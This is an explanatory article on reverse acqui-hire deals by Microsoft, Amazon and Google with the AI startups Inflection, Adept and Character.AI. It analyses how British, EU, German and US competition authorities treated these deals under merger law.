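# Reverse acqui-hires in AI: Microsoft–Inflection, Amazon–Adept, Google–Character.AI and antitrust

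## What did Microsoft, Amazon and Google do in 2024?

A reverse acqui-hire is a deal in which a large company hires a startup's founders and key staff and licenses its technology without buying the startup. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each made such a deal with an AI startup in 2024: Microsoft with Inflection AI in March, Amazon with Adept in June, and Google with Character.AI in August. In total, fewer than 200 people changed employers, and the three companies paid the startups about $3.7 billion.

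The deals raise the legal question of whether they count as mergers, which a competition authority may review, and the economic question of whether they harm competition. People often confuse the two, but a merger may do no harm, and a harmful deal may fall outside the legal definition of a merger.

### Mergers and near-mergers

Merger control is the set of rules under which an authority may review a combination of businesses and, if necessary, block or undo it. It is mostly preventive. Unlike in a cartel case, which concerns past conduct, the authority considers what a company would do differently after absorbing a rival, such as raising prices or dropping a research project. It first decides whether it has jurisdiction, meaning whether the law covers a deal of that kind and size, and only then assesses competition. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act) requires companies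 to report large deals to the government before closing them. That duty arises when a firm buys voting shares or assets, according to *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a think tank. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can open a case on its own initiative, even after a deal has closed.

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer pays the shareholders and gets the whole company: staff, code, customers, contracts and debts. An acqui-hire is legally the same, but the buyer mainly wants the engineers and may well drop the product. John Coyle, a law professor, told O'Brien and Parvini of the Associated Press that such sales typically save face, since founders who might otherwise have to liquidate can say that Amazon or Facebook bought them. In a reverse acqui-hire, staff resign from the startup and join the large company, which signs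 a licence with the startup instead of buying it. The startup continues as a separate business with the remaining staff.

Coyle rejects the name. He called Amazon's deal with Adept "a straight up poach" and compared it to a 1950s case in which people leaving a New York advertising agency took roughly 100 colleagues with them. Michael Cusumano, a business professor at MIT, told the same reporters that he saw "a new twist" in taking most of the staff and a licence while leaving the company "functioning but not really competing". Cusumano's view seems stronger, because a poacher doesn't normally pay the firm it raids, and these three buyers paid hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

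### Microsoft and Inflection, piece by piece

Inflection had three founders: Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI lab DeepMind; Karén Simonyan, a researcher; and Reid Hoffman, an investor who also sat on Microsoft's board. The company built its own large language models and a consumer chatbot, Pi. In 2023 it raised 1.3 billion dollars from investors including Microsoft, at a valuation of 4 billion. By March 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024), Suleyman was conceding that the company had not found an effective business model.

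Microsoft's chief executive told employees about the deal on 19 March in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (Nadella, 2024). He wrote that Suleyman would run a new division called Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as chief scientist, and that "several members of the Inflection team" had chosen to join them. The startup's announcement, *The new Inflection* (Inflection AI, 2024), named only the two founders as leaving, but almost the whole team of about 70 went to Microsoft. Neither company mentioned a payment, which reporters uncovered over the following days.

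*Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA decision that closed the British inquiry, gives the fullest account of the deal and divides it into five parts. The CMA redacted the sums, so the figures come from press reports.

The first part of Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a batch of job offers, which gave Microsoft a team that had just trained a large model together. One offer went to someone who had an offer from Inflection but had not yet started there. The staff got new jobs with Microsoft's resources behind them. Suleyman's package consisted of salary, bonuses and Microsoft stock vesting over ten years, and its size depended partly on how much of Inflection he owned, according to a Microsoft source cited in Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*. In an acquisition he would have been paid directly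 for his Inflection shares, but here he apparently received some of their value as compensation for his new job.

Microsoft then licensed Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement, reportedly for 620 million dollars. The licence let Microsoft sell access to Inflection's model through Azure, its cloud service. It was non-exclusive, so Inflection could keep using the technology and license it to others. The fee was large given that Microsoft, by its own account, had little interest in the models. *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say* (Garfinkle and Goldman, 2024) reports a spokesperson's explanation that the payment made Inflection's investors whole and headed off lawsuits claiming that the departing employees were stealing trade secrets. Engineers who have spent two years building a model take what they know with them, and anything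 similar they build for a new employer risks a lawsuit. A licence removes most of the grounds for one, even if Microsoft never runs the software, as a Microsoft source told The Information in a report quoted in Siegler's *This is Expensive Coffee*.

The third part of the deal was a waiver to cover the engineers' departure, since the licence covered only what they knew. Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft over soliciting and hiring the staff, in return for about 30 million dollars according to Bloomberg, or 33 million according to Fast Company. The shareholders' consent matters because the company they had valued at 4 billion dollars had just lost nearly all its staff.

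Microsoft also increased its existing line of credit to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. The Information put the renegotiated line at $140 million. Inflection was about to pay out cash to its shareholders, and the credit helped fund its operations.

Finally, under a transition services agreement, Microsoft lent Inflection some of the people it had just hired, for ad hoc engineering and technical support. Inflection still had models to run, and the people who knew how to run them had left. Such agreements are routine when a corporation sells a division, but this one is a little unusual because, formally, nobody sold a business.

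According to The Information, Inflection's investors in an early $225 million round would receive 1.5 times their money, and those in the $1.3 billion round of 2023 would receive 1.1 times. Those payouts would total nearly $1.8 billion, far more than Microsoft's fees. Unspent cash from the 2023 round probably covered part of the gap, and Siegler guesses that some of that round had arrived as cloud credits instead of money. An internal document that Fast Company saw budgeted only $380 million for buying back shares, which is close to what the early investors alone were due. The published figures don't fully reconcile, but they do indicate that investors got their money back with a modest gain.

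Inflection kept its technology, its name and Pi. It appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling custom models to businesses. It also tried to shed computing capacity it no longer needed and sought a partial refund from its cloud supplier, CoreWeave. Microsoft's fees came to about $650 million, but a person with direct knowledge of the deal told Fast Company that pay for the executives and staff probably took the full cost past $1 billion.

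### Amazon and Adept

Adept, which veterans of OpenAI and Google founded in 2022, was building software agents to operate ordinary office programs for workers. Amazon announced its deal on 28 June 2024. In an internal memo, which GeekWire printed in full in *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept*, Amazon welcomed the chief executive, David Luan, four co-founders and "a few other deeply talented team members". But Amazon told GeekWire that around 20 people would stay at Adept, which had about 100 employees according to LinkedIn. Albergotti (2024), in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*, wrote that about a third stayed. So roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the company moved.

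Amazon took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's agent technology, its family of models and a few datasets. The reported price was at least 330 million dollars, plus a 100 million dollar retention bonus for those who moved to Amazon, according to the New York Times reporters Griffith and Metz in *New AI deal*. Investors recovered roughly the 414 million dollars they had put in. The licence fee fell short of that, and Adept's remaining cash made up the difference, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout From Big Tech* (2024). Luan oversaw Adept's repayment of the investors, Albergotti reported, and about 25 million dollars went to the remaining company. Adept's head of engineering became its chief executive, and the company stopped developing general-purpose models to concentrate on products for businesses.

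### Google and Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google to found Character.AI because they thought Google moved too slowly, returned on 2 August 2024. In a statement carried by CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*, Google said Shazeer was returning with "a small number of his colleagues". That description was fair, since only about a fifth of the staff moved, mostly researchers. The newsletter item *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* puts the number at about 30. The rest stayed with the chatbot service, which had around 20 million monthly users, and the company's general counsel became interim chief executive.

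Press reports put the price between 2 and 3 billion dollars. Google's parent company, Alphabet (2024), later reported in its third-quarter accounts that it had paid 2.7 billion dollars in cash and cancelled convertible instruments, claims on Character.AI that could have turned into shares. In return, it received a non-exclusive licence to the startup's current language model technology and hired "certain employees". Griffith and Metz wrote that about 2.5 billion of the reported 3 billion dollars was to buy out shareholders. Outside investors made two and a half times their money in two years, and Shazeer, who owned 30 to 40 percent, stood to net between 750 million and 1 billion dollars.

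Alphabet's accounts, however, listed the deal under "Business Combinations" and split its value into $413 million of intangible assets and $2.7 billion of goodwill, which is whatever a buyer pays beyond the assets it can identify. US accounting rules do not let a buyer record a workforce as a separate asset, so the value of a hired team is included in goodwill. Close to nine-tenths of the recorded value therefore lay outside the technology and other identifiable assets. That fits what Google insiders told the Wall Street Journal, according to Quartz, which was that getting Shazeer and his top colleagues back was the main factor in the price. Alphabet's accounting treatment does not settle the deal's status under competition law, which has its own tests.

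| | Microsoft–Inflection | Amazon–Adept | Google–Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 19 March 2024 | 28 June 2024 | 2 August 2024 |
| Founders who moved | Suleyman, Simonyan | Luan and four co-founders | Shazeer, De Freitas |
| Share of staff | Almost all of about 70 | Two-thirds to four-fifths | About a fifth |
| Licence (all non-exclusive) | Models and other intellectual property | Agent technology, models, a few datasets | Current language model technology |
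| Reported price | $620m licence, $30m–33m waiver | At least $330m, plus $100m in retention bonuses | $2.7bn in cash, plus cancelled convertible instruments |
| Investors received | 1.1 to 1.5 times their money | Roughly their money back | About 2.5 times their money |
| Stayed behind | Pi, the technology, a new business-to-business plan | About 20 people or a third of staff, business products | Most staff, the chatbot service and its users |

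### Why not simply buy the company?

Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright was not an option because the purchase would have brought no material synergies. It had already built its own assistant, Copilot, and said it did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this "to an extent", but that some pointed to additional motives, which the CMA redacted. Amazon similarly said it had no interest in owning Adept's business and technology. It did want to use the technology, though, and told staff in the memo that the licence would "accelerate our roadmap" for agents.

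The startups' reasons had more to do with money. Training a large model takes hundreds of millions of dollars before any revenue comes in, and none of the three had found a way to keep paying for it. Adept said that continuing would have required "significant attention on fundraising". Character.AI's interim chief executive told the Financial Times that it had become "insanely expensive to train frontier models" (quoted in Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*). In its announcement, quoted in Willison (2024), the company described the same shift more positively, saying that it could rely more on other firms' models because many more were now available ready-made. The founders kept access to computing power by moving to companies that had it.

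That explains why they went, and scarce talent explains why the buyers wanted them, but neither explains why investors were repaid. Albergotti suggests that founders who may want to start another company need to avoid leaving their backers with losses. Microsoft's worry about lawsuits suggests that it also had a reason to want investors repaid.

Speed is another reason to hire a team instead of buying its company. The American Action Forum contrasts the weeks it takes to absorb a hired team with the months or years a conventional merger takes. But merger review accounts for part of that longer wait, so wanting to move fast is to some degree the same motive as wanting to avoid review.

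The evidence that the buyers set out to avoid antitrust review is strongest for Google. Google and Character.AI considered an outright acquisition but concluded that it was unlikely to get past regulators, a person familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, according to OODA Loop's extract. This account is specific but comes from one anonymous source. Three people who had worked on such deals told Griffith and Metz that the deals were driven by a desire to avoid scrutiny, without tying this to a particular company. Microsoft denied structuring its deal to keep antitrust regulators from blocking it. For Amazon, the evidence is mostly inference by outsiders such as Coyle, who thought the motive was obvious. Luan defended such deals a year later as "perfectly rational" for companies like Amazon, as Ha (2025) reported in *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire*.

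### Later deals

Similar deals soon followed. In August 2024 Amazon hired the three founders of Covariant, a robotics startup, along with about a quarter of its staff, and licensed its models for a reported 380 million dollars, according to rokosbas in *The Reverse Acqui-Hire Era*. In July 2025 Google took a non-exclusive licence from Windsurf, which makes AI coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers, for a reported 2.4 billion dollars. The American Action Forum also counts the chipmaker Nvidia's deal with Groq as a reverse acqui-hire. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of the data-labelling company Scale AI, for about 14.3 billion dollars according to most reports, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Because of that hire, the deal often appears on lists of reverse acqui-hires, while the investor Tunguz describes Scale as "sold" for 14.8 billion dollars. Neither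 label quite fits the purchase of a minority stake.

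## Is hiring a team and licensing its technology a merger in Britain and Europe?

British, EU and German authorities all examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection in 2024 and considered it a merger, but none blocked it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found no harm to competition, and the EU and German authorities found that the deal fell below the thresholds for a review. The CMA's reasoning is the most useful guide to later deals because only the CMA published a full decision, covering both whether the deal was a merger and whether it harmed competition.

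### When a team counts as a business

The CMA invited comments on 24 April 2024, opened a formal inquiry on 16 July and cleared the deal on 4 September, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). It published the full text of its decision on 24 October.

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal if two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control and the deal meets a size test. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, so a deal can qualify even if no company is acquired.

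The leading case is *SeaFrance*, a 2015 Supreme Court judgment about the ships and crews of a defunct cross-Channel ferry operator. The court distinguished between acquiring a business and acquiring "bare assets", which a company could have obtained by buying equipment and hiring people on the open market. Merger control isn't meant to cover companies that grow that way. The CMA therefore considers whether the buyer got more from the combination than it would have from acquiring the pieces separately, and whether the extra benefit exists because the pieces had already worked together in the target's business. It also looks for "economic continuity", meaning that the buyer carries on some of the target's activities. Seventy engineers who had just trained a model together might therefore count as more than bare assets, unlike seventy hired from separate employers.

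Microsoft argued that it had simply recruited people. It said that the Inflection employees who joined had each resigned and accepted an individual offer, that no agreement transferred them as a group, and that others had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. The CMA replied that the form of the contracts did not change the economic reality that the core of the team had moved to Microsoft. It also noted that Inflection's waiver of legal claims over the hiring was a precondition for the offers, and that Microsoft made them only after Inflection had signed it.

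Microsoft had a stronger argument about the conditions of its job offers. The offers did not depend on one another, and Microsoft set no minimum number of acceptances, so in principle it could have hired only a handful of engineers rather than a team. The CMA's direct reply was weak. It wrote that Microsoft's willingness to hire individuals was consistent with a competitive market for AI staff, which is close to Microsoft's own argument. But the CMA also found that Microsoft and Inflection had made commitments designed to keep the team together (it redacted the details), and it was judging a completed deal in which nearly everyone had moved.

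Microsoft said it needed the licence only so that its new employees could use what they knew without being sued. Inflection still owned the technology and could license it to anyone. The CMA answered that the licence covered all of Inflection's intellectual property relevant to building models and chatbots, so Microsoft now had the staff, the know-how and the right to use the technology. Ownership was worth less to Inflection once the team had left, because models go out of date quickly unless skilled people keep developing them. The CMA also noted that Inflection had needed some of its engineers back on loan.

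Inflection also kept Pi, and Microsoft argued that Inflection therefore still controlled the chatbot's future. On 30 August 2024, days before the decision, Microsoft sent the CMA a new Inflection blog post as further evidence. In it, Inflection said it would limit free users' messages to ease the strain on its computing resources, and would let users export their data. Inflection did still control Pi, but it was restricting free use while it turned to business customers.

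The CMA needed to show only that Microsoft had acquired part of Inflection's activities. It found that the former Inflection team had continued its consumer AI work at Microsoft. Microsoft objected that this did not continue Inflection's business, because the consumer chatbot was a showcase for products that companies would pay for and the two were inseparable. The CMA found that Inflection's work on business products had barely begun. To show that the consumer work had continued, it relied on Microsoft's board papers, Suleyman's remarks to staff and planning documents from before and after the deal. It redacted almost all the quotations from them, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the old and new plans matched. It concluded that Microsoft had gained a team with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working", which it could not have assembled by hiring on the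 open market.

The CMA also wrote that hiring a team and its know-how could be enough to give it jurisdiction, "even without further assets", and at one point that the core Inflection team "would be sufficient in itself". The outcome did not depend on this statement, because Microsoft had also taken a licence. The CMA did not say what share of a company's staff must move for hiring to count as a merger. Google's deal with Character.AI would be a harder case, since only about a fifth of the staff moved and Character.AI kept its chatbot service and users. But those who left were mostly researchers, and Character.AI then stopped training frontier models, so the CMA could plausibly have argued that Google had acquired the model-building part of the business.

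### The share of supply test

Inflection earned too little in Britain for the deal to meet the turnover test, so the CMA used the share of supply test. Under this test, the two parties must together supply at least 25 percent of some good or service in the UK, and the deal must add to that share. The CMA has wide discretion over what to count and how. It counted UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, the month before the deal, using figures from the web-traffic firm SimilarWeb.

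On that measure, the CMA put the combined share at 60–70 percent. Pi and Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, each had 0–5 percent, so together they had at most 10 percent, far short of the threshold. The rest of the combined share came from OpenAI's ChatGPT.

The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because it believed Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI had given Microsoft the ability to "materially influence" OpenAI's policy. Material influence is the lowest level of control that UK merger law recognises. The CMA was still investigating the partnership separately at the time, and it wrote in a footnote that it had not yet reached a view on whether the partnership fell within merger control. If it had not counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, the CMA would have had to find a different measure or drop the inquiry.

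Microsoft's main objection was that Pi's share should not count, because Pi, its users and their data had stayed with Inflection. The CMA responded that Pi's visits just before the deal were the best available measure of the business whose team Microsoft had taken. That follows if the team was the business, so the response depends on the CMA's finding about what counted as the enterprise.

Microsoft also criticised the data, which left out mobile apps and covered only 14 chatbots that Microsoft itself had picked on a best-efforts basis. This criticism matters less, because the combined share would have fallen below 25 percent only if the chatbots missing from the list had at least 1.4 times as many visits as the 14 listed ones together.

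### Why the CMA cleared the deal

Having established jurisdiction, the CMA had to decide whether the deal created a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition, which would have led to an in-depth investigation. It compared competition after the deal with competition before it, since nobody had proposed a different counterfactual. It examined the possible loss of Inflection as a competitor in consumer chatbots and in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots and other products run.

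Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots by UK visits, and the CMA noted that it was much smaller than the ninth. Its share stayed flat between January and April 2024 while many rivals grew. Inflection had promoted Pi's emotional intelligence, its ability to respond to a user's mood in a natural style, but several competitors told the CMA either that they weren't focusing on this or that other chatbots could do it too. Many competitors knew little about Inflection. Microsoft regularly tracked other rivals in its internal documents but seldom mentioned Inflection.

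There was less competition to lose in foundation models. Inflection had only begun to approach business customers, and its website offered a waiting list. One potential customer told the CMA that it had considered testing Inflection's model but that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer comparable qualities. Another could not identify anything that made Inflection stand out.

This is strong evidence that Pi was a weak competitor in early 2024, but the evidence on what the team might have built next is weaker. Two competitors named the engineers and leaders as Inflection's main advantage, and the CMA agreed that they were talented. Other companies gave the CMA no evidence on whether Inflection could have become a stronger competitor. The CMA nonetheless concluded that Inflection's capacity to innovate was not strong compared with its rivals', and that those rivals could copy its features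 if users came to value them.

The team could be central enough to count as a business and still too unimportant to matter for competition, because a group can be worth hiring together without being hard to replace in the market. One person told the CMA that other teams were just as strong. The CMA's analysis was limited, however, because both possible harms it considered concerned the loss of Inflection as a rival. It did not examine, as a separate harm, whether adding the team to Microsoft's computing power and distribution would make Microsoft harder to challenge.

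### The European Commission and Illumina/GRAIL

In a statement of 18 September, the European Commission (2024) said it considered that Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots. Inflection had also announced, on the day of the deal, that it would switch to building AI for businesses. The Commission therefore regarded the agreements as a structural change in the market, and so as a concentration, the EU's term for a merger.

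This reasoning depends more on what the startup did afterwards than the CMA's does. It would apply better to Adept, which stopped developing general-purpose models, than to Character.AI, which kept running its chatbot.

The deal did not meet the EU's notification thresholds, and the companies had not notified it in any member state. The European Commission could therefore review it only through Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which allows a member state to ask the Commission to examine a merger below the thresholds if it affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition in the state making the request. In July 2024 the Commission decided that the deal met these conditions and invited member states to refer it, and seven did so.

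The Dutch competition authority, ACM, was one of them. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, ACM said it feared the loss of an innovative newcomer, which would leave consumers and businesses with less choice. It also said Pi's user base had grown substantially in a short time, whereas the CMA found almost no growth in early 2024. Both may be right, since Pi launched only in May 2023 and could have grown quickly before levelling off. But the CMA had more recent figures, and ACM was asking for an investigation rather than reporting the results of one.

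The requests failed because of an unrelated case. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, had bought GRAIL, a developer of cancer tests with no revenue in Europe. The European Commission accepted a referral of the deal in April 2021 and later prohibited it, although it met neither the EU thresholds nor those of the countries concerned. Critics called this regulatory overreach, according to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024), while the Commission argued that such deals could be "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a startup to shut it down.

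The EU's General Court sided with the Commission in 2022, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 3 September 2024. It held that the Commission "is not authorised to encourage or accept referrals" of this kind, as quoted in *Illumina/GRAIL*, an analysis by the Belgian law firm Eubelius. Girardet, Saha and colleagues (2024) explain in *Top EU Court Annuls European Commission Block of Illumina/Grail Acquisition* that, after the ruling, a national authority cannot refer a deal that it has no power to review under its own law. Article 22 dates from a time when some member states, including the Netherlands, had no merger control and needed the Commission to review deals for them. The Commission had been using Article 22 to review deals that countries with merger control had chosen not to cover.

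All seven states withdrew their requests, and the European Commission closed the procedure without a decision. Its view that the deal was a concentration therefore comes from a public statement that Microsoft never had reason to challenge in court. The statement is a good indication of how the Commission would argue in a similar case, but it is a weak precedent.

### Germany's transaction value test

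German merger control can, in principle, apply to the purchase of a startup with hardly any revenue, because it considers a deal's price as well as turnover. A deal worth more than 400 million euros is open to review if the target has substantial operations in Germany. The Bundeskartellamt, the federal competition authority, examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and with Inflection's shareholders. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), it reported on 29 November that the deal exceeded 400 million euros and concluded that hiring the workforce and obtaining rights to the technology together amounted to a de facto takeover.

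Pi, however, had too few users in Germany for Inflection's operations there to count as substantial, and the Bundeskartellamt dropped the case. Its president, Andreas Mundt, still presented the outcome as proof that German law covers such deals and allows them to be prohibited if necessary. He was right that they can count as mergers, but a German review also requires a high price and a substantial German user base, and a startup whose main asset is its research team may well have no users there. Amazon's deal with Adept might also have fallen short on price, since the reported licence fee of at least 330 million dollars was, on its own, below the threshold of 400 million euros.

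The Bundeskartellamt based its finding on the staff and the agreements together. Unlike the CMA, it did not suggest that hiring a team would be enough by itself to count as a merger.

### The rules as of December 2026

After Illumina/GRAIL, the most direct way for EU countries to get small deals reviewed again is to give their own authorities a call-in power, which lets an authority demand a review of a merger that falls below the usual thresholds but looks harmful. Because a country with this power can review the deal itself, it can also refer the deal to the European Commission. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, asked for a call-in power when it withdrew its request.

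The Commission and the national authorities warned in the European Competition Network's *Joint Statement on the implementation of merger call-in mechanisms*, issued on 23 June 2026, that thresholds based only on turnover may miss harmful mergers. They described call-in powers as an "appropriate, useful and effective tool" (quoted in Clifford Chance, *ECN issues Joint Statement on the implementation of merger call-in mechanisms*, 2026). But an Irish competition official told a conference that month that, of the nine countries with such powers, nearly all except Italy had called in only one merger (MLex, 2026). A call-in power removes only the problem of thresholds, so an authority using one on a reverse acqui-hire would still have to show that hiring a team and taking a licence amounted to a merger under its national law.

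The Commission adopted new Merger Guidelines on 7 December 2026, for mergers notified from 1 January 2027. They include its first guidance on killer acquisitions and an "Innovation Shield" for unproblematic mergers involving research projects and innovative startups (EUbusiness, *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities*, 2026). The shield would probably not have helped Microsoft, Amazon or Google. All three are designated gatekeepers under the EU's Digital Markets Act, and the April draft excluded gatekeepers from the shield (Foo, *EU overhauls merger rules amid calls for European champions*, 2026).

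The guidelines matter less for these deals than headlines about killer acquisitions suggest, because they cover how the Commission assesses a merger it already has the power to review. They would not have given it power to review the Inflection deal. The law firm Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026) noted that the draft left the legal test unchanged. The Inflection deal was also only loosely a killer acquisition, because Microsoft left Pi with Inflection and wanted the people who had built it.

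In a consultation that ran from January to March 2026, the British government proposed narrowing the CMA's powers. Mondaq's *UK government consults on proposals to improve the mergers and markets regimes* explains that the CMA would have to calculate shares of supply using criteria already listed in the legislation, such as value, price, quantity and capacity. It could no longer choose any other measure it thought suitable. The government also wants a fixed list of criteria for material influence, according to Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime*. Under these rules, the CMA would have had to defend website visits as a measure of quantity in the Inflection case, and it would have needed to fit Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI into the new list before counting ChatGPT. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* reports that the government announced a Competition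 Reform Bill in May 2026 to carry its reforms forward.

Yet the CMA may no longer need to rely on ChatGPT to establish jurisdiction over a deal like this. Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* lists a "hybrid" test alongside the turnover and share-of-supply tests. Since January 2025, this test has covered deals in which one party already has at least a third of the UK supply of a good or service and UK turnover above £350 million, as long as the other party has a link to the UK. The two don't have to be competitors. Microsoft could probably meet the share requirement with Windows alone, and Pi was available in Britain.

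## Do these deals escape merger review in the United States?

Reverse acqui-hires have so far avoided the US requirement to report large deals before closing them, but that does not protect them from a lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), which share responsibility for reviewing mergers, have looked into several of the deals, according to press reports. By early December 2026, neither had publicly brought a case over any of them.

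### Reporting a deal and challenging it

Companies that report an acquisition of shares or assets under the HSR Act must wait, normally up to 30 days, before closing it. In 2026 the reporting threshold is $133.9 million, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). It was slightly lower in 2024, and all three of that year's deals were well above it. The companies did not file because they believed they were not buying shares or assets.

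Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company to acquire shares or "any part of the assets" of another if the deal may substantially lessen competition. It applies whether or not the companies had to report the deal, so the government can sue over a harmful deal that was not reportable. The government can also seek a fine when companies fail to report a deal they were required to report, even if the deal is harmless.

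The 1914 law covered only purchases of shares, and Congress extended it to assets in 1950. Congress added the reporting requirement in 1976 because companies are hard to separate once they have combined. In *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, Fridman (2026) describes this as a history of closing loopholes and argues that regulators should close another. Congress closed the earlier ones by changing the statute, whereas Fridman wants the FTC to reinterpret it.

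### What counts as an asset?

The FTC office that runs the reporting system has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset and that hiring people, even key people, does not have to be reported, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). On that view, a company could buy a non-exclusive licence at any price, even $20 billion, without filing.

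An exclusive licence is closer to a sale because it shuts out everyone else. The FTC requires drug companies to report transfers of exclusive patent rights, even if the patent's owner keeps a limited right to manufacture for the licensee. A federal appeals court upheld this rule in 2015. Fridman goes too far in inferring from it that a transfer of rights need not be exclusive to count as an acquisition. An owner that may only manufacture for its licensee has kept very little, while Inflection could license its models to Microsoft's competitors. The court also relied on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court overturned in 2024, so the FTC would now find it harder to defend a broad reading of "assets".

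A licence described as non-exclusive may still be subject to merger analysis. In guidelines from 2017, the FTC and DOJ said they would apply that analysis to a licence that was "exclusive in fact". HSF Kramer gives the example of a company that grants a licence and then dissolves. Inflection's change of business after the deal might support a similar argument, but the argument is harder to make for Character.AI, which kept running its chatbot.

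The third piece is the paid waiver of legal claims. Fridman points out that if the FTC started counting non-exclusive licences, companies could assign more of the price to the waiver. She therefore proposes treating the whole package as an acquisition of the startup's know-how.

Fridman's best evidence comes from divestiture orders, in which the authorities let a merger proceed if the companies sell part of the business to someone else. These orders often list know-how among the assets for sale, and a 2019 FTC order involving US Foods defined business information to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees". She argues that if a company can sell know-how under such an order, another can acquire it in a reverse acqui-hire.

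The comparison is helpful but incomplete. Under a divestiture order, a company hands over know-how together with a business it controls. Engineers who resign take their general skills with them, and their old employer has no right to sell those skills. Fridman acknowledges that no divestiture order has defined the employees themselves as assets. The argument works better for what Inflection could have withheld, such as its trade secrets and its right to sue, and Microsoft did pay Inflection for those.

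### The rule against avoidance

Even if each part of a deal is exempt, FTC Rule 801.90 bars companies from using exempt parts to disguise a reportable deal. Under the rule, the authorities must disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the HSR Act to "the substance of the transaction". They therefore have to show both that the companies chose the structure to avoid filing and that the underlying deal was an acquisition of shares or assets.

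In past cases the buyer ended up with shares. In the late 1980s some investors kept their holdings below the reporting threshold by having an investment bank buy a company's shares and hold them until the investors were ready to take them over. Donald Trump agreed to pay $750,000 to settle one of these cases in 1988. In 2016 Canon paid $6.1 billion for Toshiba's medical equipment business before getting clearance, while a specially created company held the voting shares. Canon and Toshiba settled in 2019 for $2.5 million each.

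HSF Kramer argues that reverse acqui-hires differ from the old cases because nobody secretly holds shares for the buyer and no later step gives it the company. That makes the old cases poor precedents for the government, but they also do little to protect the companies, because most ended in settlements and left the courts few chances to interpret the rule.

After the Canon case, FTC staff published a broader test based on the benefit that led the companies to choose the deal's structure. If that benefit comes from avoiding or delaying a filing, the staff treat the structure as an avoidance device, even if the companies had a legitimate reason to want the benefit. Toshiba had urgently needed the money before its financial year ended, but the staff did not accept that as an excuse. Companies may choose a structure for an unrelated tax benefit, even if it also removes the need to file.

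Under this test, wanting to close quickly is a weak defence, because some of the time saved comes from skipping the waiting period. Microsoft's explanation that it had no use for the rest of Inflection would be a stronger one, if true, because it has nothing to do with filing. Google looks the most vulnerable on motive because, according to an anonymous account, it considered buying Character.AI and concluded that regulators would object. But only about a fifth of Character.AI's staff moved, so Google's deal is the hardest of the three to describe as an acquisition in substance. Microsoft took nearly all of Inflection's team, but there is little public evidence about its motive.

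Because motive matters, *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*, by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to consider documenting why they did not report such a deal. The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is a little over $50,000 a day, so a full year's violation would cost about $20 million, roughly 3 percent of what Microsoft paid Inflection.

### The inquiries and the officials' statements

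The authorities have confirmed little about their inquiries. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured its deal with Inflection to avoid review. The FTC had published no findings by May 2026, according to Fridman. On 11 July 2024 three senators wrote to the FTC and DOJ about Amazon and Adept, and five days later CNBC reported that the FTC was looking into that deal. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) describe this as an informal inquiry prompted by the July letter. The timing is consistent with their account, although two of them had signed the letter.

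Critics of reverse acqui-hires often cite a January 2025 FTC staff report on partnerships and investments between the largest cloud providers and AI developers (FTC, 2025). In these continuing relationships, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, the developer keeps its team. The senators quote the report's warning that such partnerships could lock in the dominance of large firms, but the FTC was studying a different kind of deal from reverse acqui-hires.

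Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the DOJ was investigating Google's deal with Character.AI. In their February 2026 letter, the senators described the investigation as ongoing, but their cited source was the Bloomberg article from nine months earlier.

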